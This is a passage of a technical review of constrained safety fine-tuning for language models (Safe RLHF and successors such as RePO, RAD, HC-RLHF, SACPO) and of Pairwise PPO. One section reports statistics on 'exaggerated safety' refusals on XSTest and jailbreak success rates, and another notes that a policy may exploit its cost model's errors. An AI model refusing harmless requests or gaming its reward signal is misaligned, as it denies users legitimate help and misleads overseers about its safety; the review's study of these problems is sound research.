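The third ablation replaced the cost model with a safety classifier, which learns from the safe and unsafe labels but not from the rankings. Harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. One likely reason is that the labels don't distinguish a bad answer from a worse one, so the classifier gives the policy little guidance until an answer nears the boundary between safe and unsafe.

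The safety labels help with ranking too. The first-round cost model, trained on both safety labels and rankings, correctly predicted 74.47% of harmlessness rankings, about five percentage points more than a model trained on rankings alone. The first-round model also correctly classified 95.62% of answers as safe or unsafe.

That classification accuracy fell to 84.54% in the second round and was 85.88% in the third. By the third round, about 89% of the answers in the collected pairs were safe, so if the test data had the same mix, a rule that called every answer safe would have scored slightly higher than the cost model. The model could still rank answers usefully, ordering 74.17% of pairs correctly. But the multiplier depends on the zero point, and the evidence for the zero point is weaker in the round that produced Beaver-v3 than in the round the ablations examined.

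### What produced the gain?

Dai and colleagues say red-teaming made the later models more harmless. But in the second round they also tightened the cost limit, quadrupled the multiplier's step size, and put less weight on imitating Alpaca's example answers. Red-team prompts made up only about a tenth of the total, and no run repeated that round without them, so the improvement could have come from those prompts, the stricter limit, or both.

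The experiments also didn't include a standard RLHF model trained for three rounds with the same prompts, and this omission matters even more for the headline result. The combined-label model had only one round of training. Each round added about 30,000 newly labelled pairs of answers from the latest model, which would probably have helped standard RLHF too. The fall from 53.08% to 2.45% therefore measures the effect of the whole programme of labelling, attacking and retraining. The first-round ablations suggest that the cost model and the adaptive multiplier contributed, but they don't show how much of the final fall is due to either.

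The test set may also make Beaver-v3 look better than it is. Dai and colleagues say they kept the public test prompts out of training, but they don't say whether they did the same with the red-team prompts. Even if they did, those prompts came from the same attack campaigns as the training data, and the paper reports no new campaign against Beaver-v3. Every test conversation had a single turn, so the results don't cover users who rephrase a refused request or work towards it gradually.

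### Safe RLHF-V: the same method with images

*Safe RLHF-V*, by many of the same researchers, extends the method to models that also take images. It appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 and reports gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness.

The team first built a new dataset, BeaverTails-V, because in existing ones the image often made little difference to whether a request was harmful. With Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the models they trained, adding the image raised the share of unsafe answers from 4.0% to 10.8% on an earlier dataset, SPA-VL, and from 3.6% to 27.6% on BeaverTails-V. The researchers collected images from the Yandex search engine for 20 categories of harm, generated eight prompts per image with a language model, and gathered several models' answers to 32,000 prompts. Each pair of answers has separate preferences for helpfulness and safety, and unsafe answers also have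 a severity level. The researchers justify their labelling by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators, so some of the "human feedback" in the paper's title seems to have come from an AI model.

Training was unstable when the original algorithm was copied directly, and ordinary updates to the Lagrange multiplier could make the model collapse. Capping the multiplier fixed this. In the training run the paper shows, the multiplier quickly reaches the cap and stays there while unsafe answers become rarer. It then oscillates before falling to zero as the policy meets the safety limit.

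Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model predicted 82.2% of preferences and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, they predicted 86.3% and 80.4%.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and GPT-4o compared each trained model with its original on five test sets. A win rate of 0.5 means no change. Averaged over the test sets, Safe RLHF-V's win rate was 0.67 to 0.71 for safety and 0.67 to 0.75 for helpfulness, depending on the model. The headline gains therefore appear to be increases relative to 0.5 (0.67 is 34% higher), rather than percentage-point drops in harmful answers.

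The baselines were three existing methods for image models (RLHF-V, LLaVA-RLHF and MM-RLHF), along with DPO and PPO trained on either the helpfulness or the safety preferences. Several baselines beat Safe RLHF-V on either helpfulness or safety alone. On the BeaverTails-V test set with LLaVA-1.5-7B, PPO trained only for safety reached a safety win rate of 0.957, against 0.579 for Safe RLHF-V. *Safe RLHF-V* claims that its method balances the two qualities, and the method's helpfulness win rate on that test set was 0.770. But each baseline in the main comparison learned from only one kind of preference, so a method that learned from both had an obvious advantage in balancing them.

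A separate ablation on Qwen2-VL-7B is more informative, because both methods it compares use the reward and cost models. Results with a fixed weight depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. The adaptive multiplier kept both win rates near 70% whatever its starting value. This supports the 2023 experiment's conclusion that the adaptive multiplier removes the need to find a good weight by trial and error.

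What "safety" means in all these results depends on the instructions given to GPT-4o, the judge. It scores harmlessness from −3 to 3, with 0 for a bare refusal and up to 3 for a refusal with detailed reasons, and it may not declare a tie. In one example, a user asks how to manipulate colleagues without being noticed. The original model replies only that it can't assist, while the trained model calls manipulation unethical and describes honest ways to influence people. GPT-4o rates the trained model's answer as safer, although neither answer helps the user manipulate anyone. A higher safety win rate can therefore reflect fuller explanations as well as less harm.

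## Does a limit on average harm keep individual answers safe?

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts. Ninety of its answers have a cost of −5, well inside the safe region, and ten have a cost of +10, which means they are almost certainly harmful. The average is −3.5, so the model meets Safe RLHF's strictest limit of −3 even though one answer in ten is harmful. Because the average is below the limit, the Lagrange multiplier would fall, and training would put less weight on harm.

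Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and show that it happens in practice. They took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and found that further training under the average limit made it no safer. The Safe RLHF models in their tests show the same pattern. One built on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, yet 9% of its answers had a positive cost. Another, built on Llama 3.2 3B, had an average cost of −6.9, and 23% of its answers had a positive cost.

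### Stopping safe answers from offsetting harmful ones

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the costs above zero:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x) - \lambda \max(C(y,x),\,0)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $\max(C,0)$, a very safe answer contributes zero and can't offset a harmful one. The average of $\max(C,0)$ is 1 in the opening example, and it reaches zero only when no answer has a positive cost.

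An advantage doesn't show whether an answer was safe, so RePO splits each batch by the sign of the cost. Safe answers get an ordinary PPO update on reward alone, while unsafe answers get Safe RLHF's combined update on reward and cost. The weight $\lambda$ grows after every batch that contains a violation and never falls, although Peng and colleagues cap it.

The RePO paper proves that this objective is equivalent to requiring $C(y,x)\le 0$ for every prompt and answer. The proof lets $\lambda$ grow without bound, so it describes the goal of training, not the model produced by a run that caps $\lambda$. The requirement also depends on the learned cost model, so RePO applies no penalty if that model assigns a harmful answer a negative cost.

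On Alpaca-7B, 96% of RePO's answers had a cost of zero or less, compared with 91% of Safe RLHF's, and RePO's answers also earned more reward. The cost model that scored the answers had also guided the training, so RePO may have gained partly by exploiting that model's errors. But GPT-4 ranked the methods in the same order on a different mix of prompts, judging 72% of RePO's answers safe and 51% of Safe RLHF's. Although RePO penalizes every violation, GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of its answers unsafe.

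A penalty that looks almost the same can leave the averaging problem untouched. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed weight and maximise

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max(J_C(\theta),\,0),$$

where $J_C$ is again the average cost measured against the limit. Here the averaging comes before the cut at zero. In the opening example $J_C$ is −0.5, so the penalty is zero and the ten harmful answers go unpunished. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample, which they think would make training brittle. Their method does remove the need to update a multiplier during training.

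The "certifiable" part is a theorem that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit on average cost by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If rewards can reach 10 and the tolerated excess is 0.1, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial without using $R_{\max}$, so the bound on their own models may be loose. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy.

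Another option is to limit the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, do this with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Imagine sorting a reference model's costs from lowest to highest, doing the same for the new model, and comparing the two lists rank by rank. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, its distribution is at least as safe throughout, a relation known as first-order stochastic dominance. With $Q(q)$ for the cost at rank $q$, where $q$ runs from 0 to 1, the constraint is

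$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa.$$

The weights $w(q)$ determine how much each rank counts. For example, putting all the weight on the worst tenth of answers targets their average cost, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the opening example this average is +10, and the ninety safe answers don't affect it.

RAD doesn't guarantee dominance, because its constraint doesn't count the ranks at which the new model is worse. Suppose that 90 of the reference model's answers have a cost of 5 and the other ten have a cost of 8. With equal weights, the left-hand side of the constraint is 9 for the model in the opening example. That model therefore satisfies the constraint for any $\kappa$ up to 9, although its worst answers are more harmful than the reference model's. The paper's guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if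 the new model is no longer worse at any rank, which Chittepu and colleagues say typically happens as training converges. The guarantee is relative to the reference model and also relies on learned costs.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, with seven choices of weights and three runs of each. Their cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. The CVaR version reached 97% but was somewhat less helpful, while three other versions that put more weight on the upper ranks reached 96% and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Equal weights gave 92%, as expected, because they come close to limiting the average again. A version that concentrated its weight on a single rank gave only 88%, so limiting more than the average helps only if the weights cover the harmful tail well.

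### A statistical guarantee on the average

Safe RLHF also estimates its average cost from samples, so a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by holding back some prompts for a final test. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains under a pessimistic limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then runs the trained model on $n$ held-back prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average,

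$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the sample average, $s$ is the sample standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

In the opening example, $s$ is about 4.5. With 100 answers and 90% confidence, $U$ is about −2.9, so the model narrowly fails a limit of −3. With 4,000 answers in the same proportions, $U$ is about −3.4 and the model passes. The larger test measures the average more precisely, but one answer in ten is still harmful.

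The theorem in the paper guarantees that the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model that breaks the limit, where the user chooses $\delta$. A model breaks the limit if its average learned cost is too high over prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee can weaken after deployment if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection.

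A more basic problem is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model on rankings alone. It omits the classification term that, in Safe RLHF, makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. So although the guarantee is statistically sound, its cost threshold has no firm connection to what annotators called safe.

In 30 runs on Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta$ set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur about 4% of the time. In single runs at each of five limits on Llama 3.2 3B, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Part of that advantage comes from aiming below the stated limit, which Safe RLHF can also do by increasing its margin $d$. GPT-4 compared the two models on 100 test prompts and rated HC-RLHF less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29.

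### When the learned cost is wrong

All of these limits apply to a learned cost, so several researchers have tried to improve the cost model. Pandit and colleagues object to mixing comparisons with safety labels. Five answers to a prompt give five labels but ten comparisons, and the imbalance grows with the number of answers. The comparisons push the costs of two safe answers apart, which can raise the cost of the worse one above zero.

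They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock. The answer said that this couldn't realistically be done without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith, but the cost model rated the answer unsafe. It also gave an unsafe rating to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

Their replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers with human safety labels, including harmless answers that contain sensitive words. Out of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the classifier passed 786, and human reviewers agreed that 714 of those were safe. Safe RLHF's own cost model passed only 94 of the 1,000. In Peng and colleagues' results, however, a Safe RLHF cost model passed 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers. The prompts differed, but such a wide gap suggests that the two teams scaled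 the scores or set the boundary differently. Dai and colleagues' ablation is also evidence against using a classifier, since harmlessness improved much less when they used a plain one as the cost signal. Careful choice of training examples may matter more here than the choice between a classifier and a ranking model.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes a different error, in which a cost model ranks every answer correctly and gives each cost the correct sign but still gets the average wrong. If the model gave the ten harmful answers in the opening example a cost of +2 instead of +10, their order and labels wouldn't change, but the average would fall from −3.5 to −4.3. The paper argues that Bradley–Terry training tends to produce symmetric costs, whereas real harm has a long tail of severe cases, so the learned average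 is too low.

Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), adds a "dead zone" above the boundary. For an unsafe answer, the classification term becomes $\log\sigma(C-\delta)$ instead of $\log\sigma(C)$, where $\delta$ is now the width of the zone. This pushes the costs of unsafe answers higher. As training continues, the method uses fresh labels to adjust $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe behaviour matches the labelled share. The paper proves that the dead zone makes the upper tail of the learned costs heavier, but it doesn't prove that the tail then matches real harm. When the researchers set $\delta$ too high, the policy became overcautious.

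Most of the experiments use simulated robots, for which the true cost is known. Policies trained with Safe RLHF's way of learning costs exceeded the true limit in five of six tasks, while those trained with PbCRL stayed within it in all six. In one navigation task with a limit of 20, the true cost was 27.0 with Safe RLHF's method and 18.5 with PbCRL.

The argument applies less clearly to language models. Li and colleagues expect a long tail because one collision makes further collisions more likely, whereas a language model's answer gets a single harm score at the end. They also assume that human feedback contains no errors, although annotators often disagree about which answer is more harmful. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.2 1B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, PbCRL had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1% and Safe RLHF had 76.5%.

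### Doing without the reinforcement learning loop

Safe RLHF is expensive to run because it needs reward and cost models, value predictions for both, and fresh answers at every step. Wachi, Tran and colleagues, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, remove all of these. They start from the same exact solution that underlies DPO. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy is

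$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_R(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\lambda}{\beta}\,C(y,x)\big),$$

where $\pi_R$ is a policy already trained for helpfulness. Training can therefore handle helpfulness first and safety second. Their method, SACPO, runs DPO on the helpfulness pairs, then runs it again on the harmlessness pairs with $\pi_R$ as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

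The drawback is that nothing raises $\lambda$ when the model breaks the limit. Wachi and colleagues trained and compared models at several values of $\beta/\lambda$. They also averaged the weights of the helpful model with those of a very cautious one, which gives intermediate trade-offs without further training. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps an adjustable multiplier, but its method has to repeat DPO as the multiplier changes.

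SACPO still limits only average harm. Its theoretical bound applies to the true average, unlike the guarantees above, which apply to the learned one, but it assumes that true safety is a linear function of known features of the text. The bound also grows exponentially with the estimation error divided by $\beta$. An error of 0.1 makes the bound about seven times larger at $\beta = 0.1$ and nearly 500 million times larger at $\beta = 0.01$, the value the researchers used when they trained for safety first.

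SACPO models built on Alpaca-7B beat the released Beaver models on both helpfulness and harmlessness when GPT-4 was the judge. Peng and colleagues' results were less favourable. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model judged 81% of SACPO's answers safe, ten points below Safe RLHF, although GPT-4 put SACPO ahead by 60% to 51%. On Llama 3.2 3B, SACPO's average cost was +4.1, so it didn't meet even the average limit of zero.

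SafeDPO needs only one stage of training. As *BSO* (2026) describes it, SafeDPO takes ordinary preference pairs with a safe or unsafe label on each answer, and swaps the winner and loser whenever the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe. In the serial-killer example, it would make the refusal the winner. It also adds a margin to the DPO loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. *BSO* calls this margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the objective. SafeDPO needs no separate harmlessness rankings, but it loses the information in them, and it has no cost model to measure whether the finished policy meets a limit.

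*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes LARA, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. In its best-performing version, the model writes several answers to each prompt and the system picks the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. Average cost falls as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the value that just meets the limit. A developer can then change the limit without retraining, but the model has to generate several answers for every reply. The paper guarantees that the estimated $\lambda$ will be close to the best one for the average learned cost, on prompts like those in the search.

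### How Safe RLHF performs in other researchers' tests

In these papers, researchers outside the original team also retested Safe RLHF. The table shows the share of answers that each judge rated safe.

| Test | Judge | Starting model | Safe RLHF | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF's cost model | 44% | 91% | RePO, 96% |
| Peng and colleagues, Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 24% | 51% | RePO, 72% |
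| Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF's cost model | 42% | 77% | RePO, 91% |
| Peng and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4 | 22% | 46% | RePO, 69% |
| Chittepu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | Their own cost model | 55% | 93% | RAD, 88% to 97% |

Safe RLHF made the model much safer in every row, so its basic effect holds across research groups and base models. The reruns on Llama and Qwen used existing preference data without rounds of red-teaming and relabelling, so they test the algorithm itself rather than the three-round programme that produced Beaver-v3.

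Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baseline, which may explain some of the newer methods' lead. The LARA paper is informative because its baseline won. On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts with Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods tested, including SafeDPO and LARA. The result was the same with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and with a pair of scoring models, although the scoring models came from the Safe RLHF team and may favour its method.

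The same experiment gives a reason to doubt GPT models as judges. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. Its two ratings seem to reflect a single overall assessment of each answer, so a method's wins on both under such a judge may not be independent results.

Wachi and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their early experiments. GPT-4 rated safety-trained models, including Beaver-v2, as more helpful than the researchers did, so they measured helpfulness only on harmless prompts. GPT-4's tendency to favor such models may account for part of the surprising rise in helpfulness it reported for Beaver-v3, but not for the even larger rise that human judges reported.

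### Needless refusals and jailbreaks

Wachi and colleagues say that Safe RLHF often produces "exaggerated safety behaviors", meaning harmless but unhelpful answers. Pandit and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Human reviewers found that the Safe RLHF model correctly answered 221 of the harmless prompts and correctly refused 179 of the harmful ones, compared with 225 and 191 for the Certifiable Safe RLHF model. On this benchmark, Safe RLHF was hardly more prone to needless refusals than Certifiable Safe RLHF, and it was slightly more likely to answer harmful requests.

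The Safe RLHF model did far worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. Pandit and colleagues tried 120 jailbreaks, and the Safe RLHF model gave unsafe answers to 98, compared with 14 for their own model. In one case, the Safe RLHF model called money laundering highly illegal and then described passing the money through a series of accounts. Red-teamers had found the same lapse in Beaver-v1.

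The difference between 98 and 14 probably overstates the improvement, because the classifier used to evaluate the models had also guided Certifiable Safe RLHF's training and had been trained on jailbreak examples. When people compared the two models on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they found Certifiable Safe RLHF less harmful on 677 and Safe RLHF less harmful on 455.

The RAD paper provides a cleaner test using HarmBench, a public set of adversarial prompts not used for training or model selection. GPT-4o-mini judged Safe RLHF less harmful than its starting model on 68% of prompts and more harmful on 12%. The best tail-weighted versions of RAD had a modest lead over Safe RLHF. One won 28% of comparisons and lost 20%, with the rest tied. The CVaR version, which had looked safest on familiar prompts, won 29% and lost 25%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs.

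## How does Pairwise PPO learn from the difference between two answers?

Pairwise PPO (P3O) samples two answers to the same prompt and updates the policy from the difference between their rewards. The reward model in standard RLHF has no fixed zero, but P3O doesn't need one because moving the zero doesn't change the difference. Safe RLHF instead uses safety labels to give its cost model a fixed zero.

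### Same preferences, different scores

Wu and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

$$r'(y,x) = r(y,x) + \delta(x).$$

The offset $\delta(x)$ might be 10 for one prompt and −3 for another, but it is the same for all answers to a given prompt, so equivalent reward functions have the same Bradley–Terry loss on every comparison. More comparisons therefore can't determine which function is right. They also can't determine whether an answer to one prompt deserves a higher score than an answer to another, because a suitable $\delta$ reverses the order of the two scores without changing the loss.

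Real reward models give much higher scores on some prompts than on others. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six open reward models with seven to eight billion parameters to score the answers in HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but essentially none of the variation in the human ratings. The Bradley–Terry loss can't be the only cause, since three of the six models were trained on ratings instead of comparisons.

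These differences carry some information. In HelpSteer, an older dataset, human raters scored the answers to some prompts higher overall, and subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made all six models worse at picking out the best answers across the whole dataset. That information is useful for filtering training data, but it doesn't help a policy choose among answers to the same prompt.

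### How an offset enters a PPO update

If two answers to one prompt earn rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 and the value model predicts 0.5, their advantages are 0.7 and −0.3. PPO therefore makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

An equivalent reward model could score every answer to this prompt 10 points higher, making the rewards 11.2 and 10.2. Until the value model adjusts, it still predicts 0.5, so the advantages are 10.7 and 9.7. PPO then raises the probability of both answers, pushing the worse one almost as hard as the better one. P3O uses only the difference between the rewards, which is 1.0 with either reward model.

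This example treats each answer as a single step. In a longer answer, PPO credits the reward to the last token, and generalized advantage estimation spreads it backwards. If $T$ is the last token and the value model hasn't changed, the offset alters the advantage of token $t$ to

$$\hat{A}'_t = \hat{A}_t + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,\delta(x).$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an offset of 10 adds 10 to the advantage of the last token, about 6 to that of a token ten places earlier and less than 0.8 to that of a token fifty places earlier. Tokens near the end of the answer therefore get a large extra advantage unrelated to their quality. With $\lambda = 1$, every token gets the full 10.

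Standard practice removes only the part of the offset that all prompts share. OpenAI did this when it shifted InstructGPT's reward scores, and many PPO implementations do it by subtracting the average advantage of each batch.

### Deriving the pairwise gradient

P3O starts from the ordinary policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises expected reward fastest. With the prompt left out of the notation, it is

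$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y).$$

The two forms are equal because $\pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\pi(y)$. Both use the absolute reward.

**Subtract a baseline.** Taking any constant $b$ away from the reward leaves this gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1:

$$\sum_y b\,\nabla\pi(y) = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

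Wu and colleagues choose the expected reward, $b = \sum_{y_2} r(y_2)\,\pi(y_2)$. PPO trains its value model to predict this same quantity.

**Rewrite over two answers.** Substituting this baseline gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1} r(y_1)\,\nabla\pi(y_1) - \sum_{y_1,y_2} r(y_2)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla\pi(y_1).$$

The first sum covers one answer and the second covers two. Multiplying the first by $\sum_{y_2}\pi(y_2)$, which equals 1, lets the two combine:

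$$\nabla J = \sum_{y_1,y_2}\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)\,\pi(y_2)\,\nabla\pi(y_1) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\big[(r_1-r_2)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_1)\big],$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(y_1)$ and $r(y_2)$. The absolute reward has gone, and a second sampled answer has taken the place of the value model.

**Symmetrise.** This expression changes the probability of $y_1$ only. Which answer carries which label is arbitrary, so swapping the labels gives an equally valid expression. The average of the two is the pairwise policy gradient:

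$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi}\Big[(r_1-r_2)\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\Big].$$

If $y_1$ has the higher reward, the update makes it more likely relative to $y_2$, in proportion to the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, the pair has no effect. The derivation is exact, so the update averaged over sampled pairs equals the ordinary policy gradient.

RLOO uses the same formula when it samples two answers per prompt. The gradient of DPO also points along $\nabla\log(\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l))$, but its size depends on the policy's probabilities instead of the reward gap. Wu and colleagues acknowledge an earlier pairwise policy gradient for ranking problems and add clipping and the KL penalty to it.

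### Reusing answers

The derivation assumes that the current policy wrote both answers. After the first gradient step on a batch, that is no longer true, since the answers came from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. P3O corrects for the change with importance weights. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the probabilities of the two whole answers under the current policy, divided by their probabilities under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Then

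$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[(r_1-r_2)\,\rho_1\rho_2\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\Big].$$

For instance, if the policy has become 10% more likely to write each answer, the pair counts for 1.21 times as much. Large ratios would make these weights erratic, so P3O also needs a version of PPO's clip, and Wu and colleagues give two.

**Separate clipping (V1)** treats each answer much as PPO treats a token. For answer $i$, with $j$ as the other answer in the pair, training maximises

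$$\min\big(c_i\,\rho_i,\; c_i\,\text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big), \qquad c_i = (r_i-r_j)\,\rho_j,$$

and averages the two results. The code holds $c_i$ constant when it computes the gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the better answer stops exerting a pull once its ratio reaches 1.2, and the worse one stops once its ratio falls to 0.8.

**Joint clipping (V2)** limits how far the two answers move apart. Write $\Delta = \log(\pi_\theta(y_1)/\pi_\theta(y_2))$, and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ for its value under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Training maximises

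$$\min\big(w\,\Delta,\; w\,\text{clip}(\Delta,\,\Delta_{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\,\Delta_{\text{old}}+\epsilon)\big), \qquad w = (r_1-r_2)\,\rho_1\rho_2,$$

with $w$ held constant. The pull ends for both answers at once, when the log-ratio has moved by $\epsilon$ in the right direction.

The two versions can produce different updates. Suppose $y_1$ is the better answer, with a ratio of 1.15, and $y_2$ has a ratio of 0.90. Neither ratio has reached its limit, so V1 keeps raising $y_1$ and lowering $y_2$. The log-ratio between the answers has moved by $\log(1.15/0.90)$, about 0.25, so V2 stops. If updates on other prompts have instead raised both ratios to 1.30, V1 stops raising $y_1$ but keeps lowering $y_2$. V2 keeps pushing the answers apart, because it limits only the change in their relative probability, which is still zero, and not how far both probabilities rise or fall together.

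The published V1 formula includes a factor of ½ that the V2 formula leaves out, so at the same learning rate, V2's first gradient is twice as large. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which applies V2 outside language modelling, uses a simpler loss with $r_1 - r_2$ alone in place of $w$. This loss and V2's give the same first gradient step, when both ratios are 1.

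### The algorithm

Training begins with the SFT model as the policy and repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample two answers to each from the current policy, which becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
2. Score every answer with the reward model.
3. Subtract a KL penalty for the whole answer, $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x))$, to get its final reward.
4. For each prompt, take the difference between the two final rewards.
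5. Update the policy with the V1 or V2 clipped objective.

The KL penalty doesn't cancel in step 4, because the two answers usually have different penalties. Suppose the answer that scores 1.2 is eight times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model, while the other answer's probability hasn't changed. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers that answer's score by about 0.21, so the difference falls from 1.0 to 0.79.

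P3O needs no value model or advantage estimation, so it trains one network where PPO usually trains two. But it needs two answers to every prompt, so for a fixed number of sampled answers, it covers half as many prompts as a version of PPO that samples one answer per prompt.

### The invariance theorem and its condition

Wu and colleagues call an algorithm invariant if it updates the policy identically under any two equivalent reward functions, given the same prompts and answers. They prove that P3O and DPO are invariant, and that PPO is not, "given the same initialization of V".

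The proof for P3O takes one line because $\delta(x)$ cancels in $r_1 - r_2$ and appears nowhere else. The theorem uses an online version of DPO, in which the policy generates two new answers and the reward model selects $y_1$ as the winner with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, so the offset cancels there too. PPO's advantages stay the same only if the value model's predictions shift by exactly $\delta(x)$, and two runs that start from the same value model don't meet that requirement.

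The condition matters because practitioners don't always start from the same value model. InstructGPT's value model, for example, began as a copy of its reward model. With this approach, switching to an equivalent reward model with different offsets also changes the starting value model, which might already include some of the shift. But a reward model's outputs on unfinished answers don't necessarily include the full offset, so copying is only a partial remedy.

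### Doesn't the value model absorb the offset?

Training pushes PPO's value model towards the average reward for each prompt, including any offset. Once the model predicts 10 points more, the advantages return to 0.7 and −0.3. Rafailov and colleagues prove that equivalent rewards also share an optimal policy, so an offset can change only the path PPO takes towards that policy.

To see how the path changes, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, and the policy gives each answer a probability of one half. Each training step samples two answers, which may be the same. The table gives the resulting gradient, before any clipping, on the better answer's logit, the raw number that the network converts into a probability. A positive gradient makes the better answer more likely.

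| Answers sampled | Chance | PPO, no offset, value 0.5 | PPO, offset 10, value 0.5 | PPO, offset 10, value 10.7 | P3O, any offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better one twice | 25% | +0.35 | +5.35 | +0.25 | 0 |
| One of each | 50% | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| The worse one twice | 25% | +0.15 | −4.85 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

All the methods give the correct gradient on average, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But when the value model doesn't account for an offset of 10, one step in four strongly reinforces the worse answer. P3O makes no update in that case. A value model that fully accounts for the offset does better than both, since it gives the right gradient whichever answers are sampled. P3O avoids the errors of a bad value model, but its updates vary more than they would with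 a good one, because its second answer provides only a one-sample estimate of the expected reward.

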